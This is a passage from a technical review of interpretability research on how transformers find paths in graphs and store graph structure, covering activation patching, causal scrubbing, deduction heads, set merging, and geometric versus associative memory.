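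The probes decode the label of the node reached after each hop, which shows that the model traverses the graph, but none of this is evidence that it stores a depth value. A directed cycle has no root, and all its nodes are structurally equivalent, so there is no depth or role to encode. The model could still track the number of hops remaining. Swapping states between two questions with the same cycle and start node but different numbers of hops would test whether it does.

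### How patching misleads

A patch can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with four-entry hidden states. The states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. It outputs 0 for all four states.

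Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, and the network switches to class A. The switch happens entirely through a unit that never fires in normal use, so it doesn't prove that this direction carries the class. Adding an average "grid minus ring" direction to hidden states, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues did, carries the same risk. Swapping in whole states from real prompts is safer, though a real state can still be unusual next to the receiver's other states.

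One check is to measure how far a patched state lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much normal states vary in each direction, and flags anything above 2 by default. That threshold is far too low for a whole hidden state, because if states with *d* entries are normally distributed, a typical one is at a distance of about √*d*, or 32 for 1,000 entries. A better threshold would be based on the distances of normal states that weren't used to estimate the distribution.

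Redundant copies cause the opposite error, in which a state matters but patching it does little. Node 3 appears in the edge list as well as the question, and the model may read its depth from either place. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where breaking one input leaves the output unchanged. They also describe backup attention heads that take over when others fail, and cite a study in which these made up for about 70% of the loss. Sesodia and colleagues ran into a related problem with two-digit labels. When they patched only the token before the answer, the first digit followed the donor, but the second did so in under a tenth of cases. That is why they patched two tokens. A swap with no effect means little until the tester has replaced all the likely copies together. (Causal scrubbing, covered in the next section, replaces many states at once to test a complete account of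 an algorithm.)

A swap can also change more than the tester intended. Replacing label 3 at depth 1 with label 12 at depth 3 would change the answer under all three mechanisms if 12 were also deep in the receiver's tree, so the result would not show which one the model uses. In a complete binary tree, even the first swap in the paired design changes the number of edges at the node as well as its depth. A model that treats the node with fewer edges as the deeper one would then look like a model that encodes depth. The tester can prevent this by using uneven trees in which the node has the same number of edges in the donor and the receiver.

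Finally, restoring a hidden state at the very start or end of the network can change the answer without showing any computation. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, changed one relation in a chain of family relationships and then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring the changed word's vector at the input always brings back the original answer, as does restoring the last token's state after the final layer. Both would work even in an untrained network, so only the layers in between are informative. In those layers, they found that models generally started combining information from different tokens earlier when the chain was longer. They included examples the models answered incorrectly, so the result describes how models respond to a changed relation, whether or not they can solve the problem.

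Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a way to tell whether a state already contains the answer. They changed the donor so that Ann loves cod, a word missing from the receiver. Copying the last token's state into the receiver just before the model retrieved the answer didn't make the model output "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier state must have held a pointer with no target in the receiver, while the later one held the word itself. For a path question, the equivalent is a donor whose next node has a label that doesn't appear in the receiver's graph. If the model outputs that label after the swap, the patched layer is too late and an earlier one is worth trying.

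## Tracing how label comparisons become a path

Activation patching can show that a hidden state matters and roughly what information it carries, but not what algorithm the model uses. To find the algorithm, researchers guess what each layer does, usually from the tokens it attends to, and then test the guesses on the running model. Brinkmann and colleagues did this for a transformer that finds paths in trees.

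Their trees have 16 nodes with at most two children each, and the goal is always a leaf. The model has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees with the edges listed in shuffled order, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. There are more than 10¹⁷ trees of this kind, so the model can't have memorised them.

One of their example trees has two long branches:

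```
9 > 7 > 8 > 14 > 4 > 3 > 2
9 > 1 > 5 > 13 > 15 > 0 > 6 > 12 > 10 > 11
```

The root is 9 and the goal is 11, so the first node to output is 1. This is the only choice on the path, because every later node has a single child. It is hard because the goal is nine edges away and the model has only six layers.

### Reading the attention patterns

In the first layer, the attention head copies the label at the start of each edge to the position of the label at its end, so the hidden state at the 11 in `10>11` holds both labels. The same head copies the goal to the last token of the prompt, where the model will write its answer. Brinkmann and colleagues checked both steps with linear probes. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

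| Token the probe reads | What it predicts | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of an edge | Both labels of the edge | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Start of an edge | Both labels of the edge | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Last token | The goal | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The scores before layer 1 also serve as a label-only control, because at that point the state contains no information from other tokens. The start of an edge never encodes the whole edge, since the model processes tokens from left to right. The head's weights show that it attends by position in the prompt and doesn't compare labels. Within the edge list it attends to the previous token, and after the list it attends to the goal.

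The comparisons start in layer 2. The last token now holds 11, and the head attends to the edge that ends in 11, `10>11`, and copies 10. Layer 3 does the same with the edge that ends in 10 and copies 12. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse, predicting A after A B … B. Each deduction head moves up one edge, and there is no choice of branch because only one edge leads into each node.

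This leads to the hypothesis that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. On a path of five edges, layer 5 would write the correct next node and layer 6 would write the root.

### Testing the hypothesis by causal scrubbing

Attention patterns show where a head looks, but later layers may ignore what it copies. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole hypothesis about a model. Ordinary patching swaps in a state that should change the answer. Causal scrubbing makes every swap that should leave the answer alone if the hypothesis is right:

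1. Write the hypothesis as a small graph of intermediate values, and match each value to a part of the model.
2. Pick an input. Working back from the output, replace each matched part's activation with one from another randomly chosen input that has the same intermediate value. Do the same for everything that feeds into it.
3. Replace the activations of all parts that shouldn't matter with those from any random input.
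4. Repeat for many inputs and measure the average loss.

As with patching, taking the replacements from real inputs helps to keep the model in normal states.

In the example, layer 3 should write 12. The donor can be any tree in which 12 is two edges above the goal, even if the goal and all the other edges are different. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each head and computed the share of performance recovered:

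L_CS = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss from giving every token the same probability. A score of 1 means the swaps did not increase the loss.

For paths of up to five edges, they recovered close to 100%. On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers do. But swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the model confidently wrong, so those two heads must be doing something else on long paths.

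A model can score high on this scale even if it guesses where the path branches. This model has a vocabulary of 35 tokens, so L_random is ln 35, or about 3.56. Suppose the normal model were perfect and the scrubbed one picked between the root's two children at random. The scrubbed model's loss on that step would be ln 2, or about 0.69, for a score of 81%. Averaged over all nine steps of the example path, eight of which involve no choice, its score would be 98%. A tester should therefore score only the steps where the path branches.

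### Paths longer than five edges

To cover longer distances, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It does this at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas and the starts of edges, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. In the example, the last token climbs from 11 to 10, 12 and 6 by layer 4. If one register token started from 6 and another from 13, they would have these pieces by then:

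```
last token:        11, 10, 12, 6
register token 1:  6, 0, 15, 13
register token 2:  13, 5, 1, 9
```

The pieces overlap at 6 and 13, so the last two layers could join them and find that the path goes from 9 to 1. Both register tokens would have to be late in the prompt, because a token can only use edges listed before it.

A linear probe recovered such pieces from the register tokens with an F1 of 0.93. Brinkmann and colleagues then replaced the register tokens' states after layer 4 with states from other trees, testing only steps where the path branched. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that, which shows that the model uses the pieces only when the direct climb is too short to reach the goal.

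Most register tokens tend to start from a node with a particular label. For example, the one at place 36 in the prompt usually starts from the node labelled 6, unless that node is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. Renaming a tree's nodes therefore changes which pieces the model prepares. This may not change many answers, given the high overall accuracy, but a relabelling test on this model should report long paths separately.

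The last two heads also provide a fallback. They attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of the node it ends in and raises the score of the node it starts from. For most nodes, the two effects roughly cancel. Leaves only have their scores lowered, since no edge starts from them. Children of the current node avoid this reduction because the heads skip the edge that leads into them, and their scores rise if they have children of their own.

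At node 9 in the example, this favours nodes 1 and 7 over all others but doesn't distinguish between them. If 7 were a leaf, the fallback would pick 1. The fallback is often enough on long paths, because they use up most of the 16 nodes and leave only short side branches.

Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but preserved what the last two heads read from the register tokens and the ends of edges. This recovered most of the performance on paths of all lengths, which confirms that little else in those heads matters. The experiment doesn't test how the merging and the fallback work, because the swaps didn't change either.

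### Comparing labels is not label lookup

Finding label information in the hidden states isn't evidence of label lookup. After layer 4, the last token holds the labels 11, 10, 12 and 6, but 10, 12 and 6 are there only because of the edges in the prompt.

Failing to find depth encoded in the model wouldn't be evidence against structural computation either, because the current layer already implies how many steps have been taken. The scrubbing results support this for short paths. The donor trees matched on one node's label but not generally on its depth, so if later layers had needed to read that depth from the head's output, the swaps should have hurt the model's performance.

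The model does compute one structural role. After the last layer, probes could identify the current node's children with an F1 of 0.98 and which of those children were leaves with an F1 of 0.96. After layer 4, the F1 for children was zero. So a role can emerge late from label comparisons, and a tester who probed only the middle layers would miss it.

The comparisons do depend on something learned about particular labels. In this model, the 10 that starts an edge and the 10 that ends one are different tokens. Nothing in the prompt shows that they name the same node, so the model has to learn 16 such pairings in training, which are facts about the notation rather than about any graph. It would fail on a seventeenth label, even though its method is sound.

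### Merging sets of reachable nodes

A climb of one edge per layer isn't the only way to search. Saparov and colleagues, whose balanced training data appeared in the section on data audits, found a method that can double its range with every layer. The state for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it. In the chain 13 > 15 > 0 > 6 > 12, the state for 13 might go through these stages:

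| Stage | Set stored for node 13 | Merged next with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13, 15 | The set for 15, which is 15, 0 |
| 2 | 13, 15, 0 | The set for 0, which is 0, 6, 12 |
| 3 | 13, 15, 0, 6, 12 | |

The model does this for all nodes at once, and it can also run the process in reverse, storing for each node the nodes that can reach it.

Brinkmann and colleagues began with a hypothesis and tested it. Saparov and colleagues instead rebuilt the computation separately for each input:

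1. Run the model normally and record its attention weights and output.
2. In the last layer, set each attention weight that feeds the answer to zero, and then to a large value. Keep the weights whose change lowers the score of the model's prediction by more than a threshold.
3. In earlier layers, keep the weights whose change affects either the prediction or the attention weights kept in step 2.
4. Find out what each remaining attention step depends on. Replace one node label at a time with a label that isn't in the prompt, remove the information about one place in the prompt at a time, and see which changes affect the match between the two tokens.
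5. Starting from the input, keep only the steps that rely on information earlier steps have already delivered, and that lead to the output.

An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried all the path's nodes to the last token. In a six-layer model trained on balanced data, this held for 92% to 99% of inputs, depending on how far the model had to search. In an untrained model, the share never exceeded 5%. Some merges matched labels shared by two sets, while others relied on positions in the prompt, so label comparison isn't the only operation.

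Finding the merges doesn't show that they determine the answer. Saparov and colleagues also analysed a model trained on simple random graphs. It correctly answered only 26% of questions that needed five steps of search, yet the method found an unbroken series of merges in 88% of examples. In most of these examples, the model must have gathered the whole path and still answered wrongly. Causal scrubbing would be a useful second test because it measures the effect on the output.

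The trained models also didn't merge as efficiently as they could. In the model trained on balanced data, only 69% to 86% of merges combined the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues think this explains why a similar model managed searches of 14 steps but was close to guessing at 17. That model was trained on searches of up to 12 steps, which never required the full doubling.

The algorithm became harder to learn as graphs grew. Eight-layer models were trained from 14 random starts for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum size rose to 50 nodes. On 31-node graphs, increasing the model from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters didn't reliably reduce the training needed. Letting the model write out a depth-first search step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs were still harder. These were small models trained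 only on this task, so the results are weak evidence about large language models.

### A proof that training can produce graph search

These studies describe what trained models do but don't explain why training finds a search algorithm. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gave a theoretical answer for trees, where the model finds the path from goal to root and then reverses it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) extended the theory to directed graphs, which can have cycles and dead ends, and provided computer-checked proofs of its results.

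The model writes out a depth-first search. At each step, it moves to a child it hasn't visited, or back to the previous node if no unvisited child remains. Each node label is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that label's entry and 0 everywhere else, so labels can be compared exactly. Adding the vectors of the nodes visited so far also gives an exact record of those nodes.

The construction has two layers. The first copies each token's predecessor, much like the first layer in Brinkmann and colleagues' model. The second has two heads:

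- The forward head finds edges that start at the current node and gives their end nodes a score of about c₁. It subtracts c₁ from every node already visited.
- The backtracking head gives a lower score, c₂, to the node from which the search first reached the current one.

The seven-node tree from the first section has edges 4>1, 4>6, 1>3, 1>7, 6>2 and 6>5. If the search so far is 4, 1, 3, 1, the forward head finds 3 and 7, but 3 is already visited, so only 7 keeps a score of c₁. The backtracking head gives c₂ to 4. Since c₁ is larger, the model moves to 7. Node 7 has no children, so the model goes back to 1, then to 4, and then moves to 6.

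Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single layer can't do this efficiently. The product of the number of heads, the vector length and the numerical precision would have to grow at least as fast as the number of edges, which is up to N² for N nodes. With two layers, the product only needs to be about N log N. With more layers, the model can check before each move whether a child is close to the goal. A model with *k* layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) edges, or 2 edges with three layers and 9 with six. As with merged sets and the adjacency-matrix powers of Ye and colleagues, this range grows exponentially with the number of layers.

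The result about look-ahead shows only that suitable weights exist. The proof about learning covers just the two-layer model, and it makes strong assumptions:

- The first layer is fixed and already copies predecessors. In the second layer, only the weights that decide where each head attends can change.
- All training examples use one graph shape and one search through it, with the labels permuted in every possible way.
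- Training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps.
- The initial weights are tiny and treat all labels alike, but already favour matching labels over different ones in the parts that need it.

Under these conditions, the loss falls towards zero even on the worst directed graph with the same N labels. Because the labels are interchangeable in the data, each block of trained weights keeps one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, the same form that made Ye and colleagues' models unaffected by relabelling. During training, the weight on edges that start at the current node keeps growing, and the weight on other edges falls to zero. In an experiment with 16 labels, the loss on random graphs fell at the predicted rates.

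Because of the last assumption, the theorem explains how training strengthens a slight preference for matching labels, but not where that preference comes from. When Ma and Sojoudi considered equal starting weights, the outcome depended on a technical convention, and under one choice the backtracking head never became active. The theorem guarantees success on new graphs but not with new labels, and its use of one-hot vectors excludes the problem that Lazić and colleagues found, in which the vectors for unseen labels become almost identical.

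The proof starts with the copying already in place, whereas Saparov and colleagues trained every layer, so it doesn't conflict with the difficulty they had in teaching models depth-first search on larger graphs. The proof also doesn't explain Brinkmann and colleagues' circuit, which has to find the right branch before writing anything, while the two-layer search can begin with any child of the root and correct itself later.

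### What circuit accounts leave open

A circuit account covers only the inputs that researchers analysed. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer on shuffled edge lists but analysed only lists that run from the leaves up to the root. They report early signs that the model uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

Passing a scrubbing test also doesn't prove that a hypothesis is correct. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a counterexample. The task is to report whether two bits differ, and the model returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis that the model returns the second bit recovers 100% of the loss, because the swaps fix as many answers as they break. Checking the loss on each example would reveal this cancellation, which is unlikely in a model that is 99.7% accurate but could easily mislead a tester whose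 model often fails.

A vague hypothesis can also pass scrubbing. The hypothesis that layers 2 to 5 find the next node would pass no matter which algorithm those layers used, as long as they found the right node. Some automated methods have the same limitation. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* found that a five-layer model combines the edges 4-5 and 5-7 when predicting the middle node of the path 4, 5, 7, and that it combines edges in later layers when graphs are denser. This shows which edges matter, but not how the model finds them.

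Specific hypotheses tend to score worse. When Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads on a two-layer language model, the account recovered only 35% of the performance. Adding more paths for information raised this to 86%. The deduction-head account scored much better, but it describes a model trained on a single artificial task. One of the method's developers later admitted to being confused about what these percentages mean, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples.

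More than one account may also fit the same model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. It found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several incompatible algorithms that passed every swap test. By contrast, *MINAR* (2026) trained graph neural networks to find shortest paths, using five different random initializations, and found circuits that used different neurons but did the same thing. A circuit's function may therefore be easier to establish than its exact location.

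If every account that survives testing has the model comparing labels from the prompt, that is often enough to decide between label lookup and structural computation, and it matters little which neurons do the comparing. Which account is right matters more for predicting failures. A model that climbs one edge per layer and a model that merges sets can both be perfect on short paths, but they should start to fail at different distances.

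## When the model has memorised one fixed graph

If a model has stored the seven-node tree from the first section in its weights, the prompt for the path from root 4 to leaf 2 can be just `2 : 4`, with no list of edges, and the answer is still 6, 2. Swapping the labels 3 and 6 changes the correct answer to 3, 2 under the relabelling rule. But the prompt contains neither label, so it stays the same and gives the model no information about the swap.

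The tester could instead swap the labels inside the model, by exchanging the vectors for 3 and 6 wherever the model reads or writes tokens. Any model would then answer 3, 2, however it had stored the tree, so passing this version doesn't show what the model relies on. Relabelling fails as a test because the stored graph can be accessed only through its labels.

A tester can still ask how the model stores the graph. It may store a table of edges, which it has to look up one at a time, or something more like a map. With a map, it can directly read relations that never appeared in training, such as which of two distant nodes is closer.

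### Associative and geometric memory

Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the table associative memory and the map geometric memory. Let Φ(u) be the model's vector for node u, and f(u)[v] the logit it gives to node v when the prompt is u. In its simplest form, associative memory is

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b)

The node vectors are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, so they reveal nothing about the graph. All the edges are in W, and the logit is high only if u and v share one. Geometric memory needs no such matrix:

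f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

When the model has memorised one fixed graph, the vectors themselves reflect that graph. The logit falls as nodes get farther apart in the graph, even for pairs that never occurred together in training.

Take the chain 1-2-3-4. For the table, give each node a one-hot vector, so that W is the adjacency matrix. For the map, use these vectors:

```
node 1: ( 1, -1,  0)
node 2: ( 1,  0, -1)
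node 3: ( 0,  1, -1)
node 4: (-1,  1,  0)
```

A third possibility is an embedding that reflects the graph only locally, with (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for node 1, (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) for node 2, and so on. Noroozizadeh and colleagues give an example of this kind as a warning.

| Pair of nodes | Table | Map | Local embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step apart (1-2, 2-3, 3-4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps apart (1-3, 2-4) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
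| Three steps apart (1-4) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The map, the table and the local embedding agree on every edge, so no test of the edges can tell them apart. The map differs from the other two on nodes 1 and 3, which are two steps apart. It scores that pair higher than the pair 1 and 4, while the table and the local embedding score both pairs 0. A model with the table can still compute that 3 is closer to 1 than 4 is, but it has to chain lookups.

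### Finding one arm among 10,000

To see which kind of memory transformers develop, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had them store path-star graphs in their weights. When each prompt contains a new graph of this kind, models learn a shortcut for the later nodes of the path and guess the first one. For the stored version, the researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on every edge in both directions, as two-token examples. They also trained it to produce the whole path from the root to a given leaf, using 75% of the arms. They tested it on the leaves of the remaining arms, whose edges it had seen but whose paths it had not.

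The graphs had 5,000 arms of five nodes, 10,000 arms of six nodes or 10,000 arms of ten nodes, counting the root in each arm. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, accuracy on held-out leaves was as high as 100%, while picking one of 10,000 arms at random would be right 0.01% of the time. Some scores were lower, but still far above chance. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded.

If the model stored the graph as a table of edges, the first node of the path should be very hard to learn, because the model would have to look up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on up the arm. Training on the first node alone still gave accuracies of up to 100%, so the model can learn it without training on the later nodes. When trained on the whole path, the model also learned the nodes in no particular order. If it had been learning one lookup at a time, it should have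 learned the nodes nearest the leaf first.

The node vectors suggest how this is possible. A leaf's vector was more similar to the vector of the first node on its own arm than to those of the first nodes on other arms, so the model can compare the leaf with the root's neighbours and pick the best match. This takes one step however long the arm is. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors at random values, the model failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

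The same grouping appeared in models trained only on edges, so the path examples didn't cause it. Fine-tuning such a model on the path task briefly gave high accuracy on unseen arms, but performance then collapsed.

These results are good evidence against a pure table of edges, but a model could achieve them without a complete map. To find the first node, it only needs vectors that record which arm the leaf is on, not its distance along the arm. In a harder version of the task, every node branches, so each step involves a choice. Transformers scored above chance there too, but did worse when the test paths lay in branches that had supplied no training paths.

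On the large graphs, models trained only on edges pointing away from the root, without the reverse edges, did poorly at writing paths in either direction. Models trained on small graphs learned organised vectors even with edges in one direction, so the missing reverse edges may have made it harder for the model to retrieve what it had stored, rather than disrupting how it organised its vectors.

### Testing whether the geometry is global

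A good picture of the vectors isn't enough to show that the model has a map, since the local embedding above could produce a good picture too. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore combine several tests, each with its own errors.

| Test | Sign of a map | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the vectors in three dimensions | The plot resembles the graph | The plotting method can add large-scale structure to a local embedding |
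| Compute the cosine similarity of every pair | Similarity falls gradually with distance | A map may show high similarity only between neighbours |
| Project the vectors onto the graph's eigenvectors | A few leading eigenvectors dominate | Strong zigzag patterns can share the weight |
| Remove everything from the middle layer except a scale factor for each main direction of the vectors | The model still ranks every neighbour above every other node | Other scale factors might have worked where these fail |

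The eigenvectors here are those of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the adjacency matrix and the node degrees. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every node. In the leading eigenvectors, these numbers differ little between neighbours, so they describe the graph's overall shape. A random embedding spreads its weight evenly over all the eigenvectors.

The most likely cause of a false negative is a zigzag pattern, seen in some models, where adjacent nodes have very different vectors and nodes two steps apart have similar ones. Vector distance then matches graph distance poorly, even though the vectors do encode the graph. Zigzag directions help the model by lowering a node's dot product with itself, which is usually large. In the chain example that product is 2, so the map would give 1 as its own neighbour. Adding an edge from each node to itself in the training data removed most of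 the zigzags.

The last test in the table measures the smallest gap between a neighbour's logit and a non-neighbour's. On a 15-node ring, a small network with small initial vectors, trained without weight decay or dropout, had a gap of 7.87. Another network, with larger initial vectors and a lower learning rate, had a gap of −0.75, and its vectors stayed nearly perpendicular, as they would with a lookup table. Raising the learning rate or adding weight decay made its memory more geometric. A finding about one trained model therefore doesn't show what the architecture will always do.

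### What remains unexplained

Why models form a geometric memory rather than a table is an open question. The small networks can fit the edges perfectly well with a table when the vectors are frozen, so the architecture doesn't rule it out. The table is also easier to learn. In wide networks, gradient descent reached it in two steps but took about a hundred to reach the geometry.

The map also isn't a more compact way to store a sparse graph. A table of |E| edges among |V| nodes needs about |E| log |V| bits, while an embedding with *m* dimensions and Δ distinguishable values in each needs about |V| *m* log Δ. A path-star graph or a ring has nearly as many edges as nodes, so the embedding saves no space.

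Noroozizadeh and colleagues made some progress with a simpler network that has only node vectors and no middle layer. Its vectors settled on a few leading eigenvectors even when it had room for many more. But a network without a middle layer can't easily store a table, so it doesn't explain why a transformer, which can store either a table or a map, tends to learn the map. Transformers produced less orderly maps than this network, and the researchers conjecture that transformers keep some associative memory alongside the geometry. They have no general method for separating the memory from the geometry in a deep network, and their experiments cover only artificial graphs and fairly small models.

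### Reachability that training paths never show

An earlier study, *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), found a limit that looks much more like that of a lookup table. It trained transformers on paths through one directed graph. Each example gave the start, the target and then a path between them. The right next node *k* must have an edge from the current node *i* and be able to reach the target *t*. Wang and colleagues proved by construction that a one-layer transformer can store both facts for the whole graph.

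They then analysed what training puts into a simplified one-layer model, which scores each possible next node by

score(k) = M[i, k] + V[t, k]

M should learn adjacency, and V should learn reachability. The gradient for V[t, k] is the model's predicted count of *k* as the next node on training paths to *t*, minus the actual count. If *k* never occurs there, the gradient is always positive and training keeps lowering the entry, even if *k* can reach *t* in the real graph. V therefore learns only observed reachability, meaning the pairs (t, k) where *k* appeared after the start node on some training path to *t*.

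Suppose the training data contain the paths 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5, and the task is to find a path from 1 to 5. Joining the two paths gives the answer, so the next node after 1 should be 2. The edge from 1 to 2 is in the training data, so M[1, 2] is high, but 2 never appeared on a path to 5, so V[5, 2] is low. For node 4, V[5, 4] is high and M[1, 4] is low, so the scores don't reliably favour node 2.

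Wang and colleagues found both matrices in the weights of trained transformers, and the reachability matrix was incomplete, as predicted. Accuracy dropped significantly when the only way to get from the start to the target was to join pieces of different training paths.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those on path-stars. The simplified model gives every node a fixed one-hot vector, which rules out geometric memory. That doesn't explain why the ordinary transformers failed to join paths, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect it was because they trained only on paths, without separate examples of the edges.

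### An incoherent map of Manhattan

The most detailed dispute about a stored graph concerns the streets of Manhattan. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route lists its origin and destination, then only compass directions such as "N" or "SW". To identify legal turns, a model has to track the taxi's position without reading the labels of the intersections along the way.

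They made three training sets: shortest paths, shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. The models passed the usual tests. Nearly all their top predictions were legal turns, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points.

Vafa and colleagues argue that legal next moves are weak evidence of a map. Their example is a simplified version of the game Connect Four, with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A player who picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore measured whether longer continuations were consistent:

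- **Compression.** Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations. The score is the share of cases where the model treats them alike.
- **Distinction.** Routes that reach different states should allow different continuations. Recall is the share of the true differences that the model respects.

| Training routes | Current intersection, by probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
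|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

They also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The procedure used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The resulting map contained many impossible streets, including some labelled northwest that ran east. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, which produced a much more accurate map. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

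The models also performed badly with detours. When the model's choice was replaced with the least likely legal turn 75% of the time, the random-walk model completed 51% of routes validly, and the other two completed none.

### Looking for the map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the hidden states of the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden states from visits to it and subtracted the overall average. They call the resulting direction the intersection's feature. At layer 18, choosing the intersection whose average was nearest to the hidden state identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

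This result alone adds little, because Vafa and colleagues had already decoded the current intersection with a probe. The interventions are more informative. In the "teleportation" test, the taxi is one move from its destination, say just west of it, so the right move is east. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the feature of the current intersection at layer 11 and added that of another intersection next to the destination. If that intersection is south of the destination, the model should now choose north. In 200 test cases, the model made the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% with random intersection features and 0% with no edit. Over a much larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of intersections.

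A model can encode the taxi's location without encoding where each street leads. To test whether it encodes the streets too, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's feature into an otherwise averaged prompt, followed it with a legal move, and checked which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. The feature that grew most was the correct next intersection's for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%. They also trained one linear probe for each compass direction to predict the next intersection. On intersections held out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for shuffled targets.

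The steering test is the stronger evidence, because the model itself has to produce the next intersection. Latitude and longitude are easy to read from the intersection features, so a probe could learn roughly what "one block north" means without the model having stored each street. But the steering test can miss streets the model has stored. As one smaller model trained, its top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2% while its probe score rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the averaged prompt became less like the model's usual inputs, and they treat successful steering as sufficient but not necessary evidence of stored streets.

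### How a good map produces illegal turns

The features for the 4,516 intersections overlap because they share a small part of the hidden state, where 244 of the 1,600 dimensions hold 90% of their variance. Suppose the true intersection's feature has a strength of 500 and a wrong one has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with it. The overlap alone gives the wrong feature a strength of 325, so noise has to add more than 175 to make it look more active than the true one. If the true feature weakens to 240, that gap shrinks to 84. When the wrong feature looks more active, the model may act as if the taxi were somewhere else.

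Such errors are often harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. A turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is then also legal at the right one, and the model can recover using its record of earlier positions.

The problem occurs mainly on long rides. Training routes started a median of 9 moves from their destination, compared with 32 for the routes used to draw the map. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the destination made up 0.1% of normal states and 5.4% of states in this harder test. However, 57.4% of the rides that left the map did so in such states.

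Beckmann and colleagues tested the explanation by both causing and preventing errors. Weakening the true feature and adding noise made the model choose illegal turns from states where its position had been represented correctly. They attribute two groups of failures, which together account for about half of the illegal turns, to overlapping features. Removing noise from these failing states cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80% in one group and 90% in the other. In another 29% of illegal turns, the position signal had broken down so badly that the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the right one. Interference between similar features is therefore an important but incomplete explanation.

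As a final check, the researchers added the correct intersection's feature after every move. The share of rides that stayed on the map rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, though many detours still failed. Because the edit supplies the correct position from outside, these gains show that the model can use good position information but don't show that it can produce that information itself.

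To choose a route, the model uses its map together with a separate encoding of the destination's direction. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this "goal compass", at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but success on the longest trips fell from 94% to 23%.

### What the behavioural measures still establish

A low compression score can come from errors later in the ride, even when the model recognises that two routes have reached the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection from both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the position at the end of both routes remained readable in 99.8% of cases. A high score can also mislead, because two routes can agree on wrong continuations.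 Early in its training, one small model scored 0.404 when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the map.

The drawn map has a similar weakness. Its control spread errors at random, but a model that loses track of its position may make several related errors in a row. The control rules out isolated errors as an explanation, but not a model that has a good map and tracks its position poorly.

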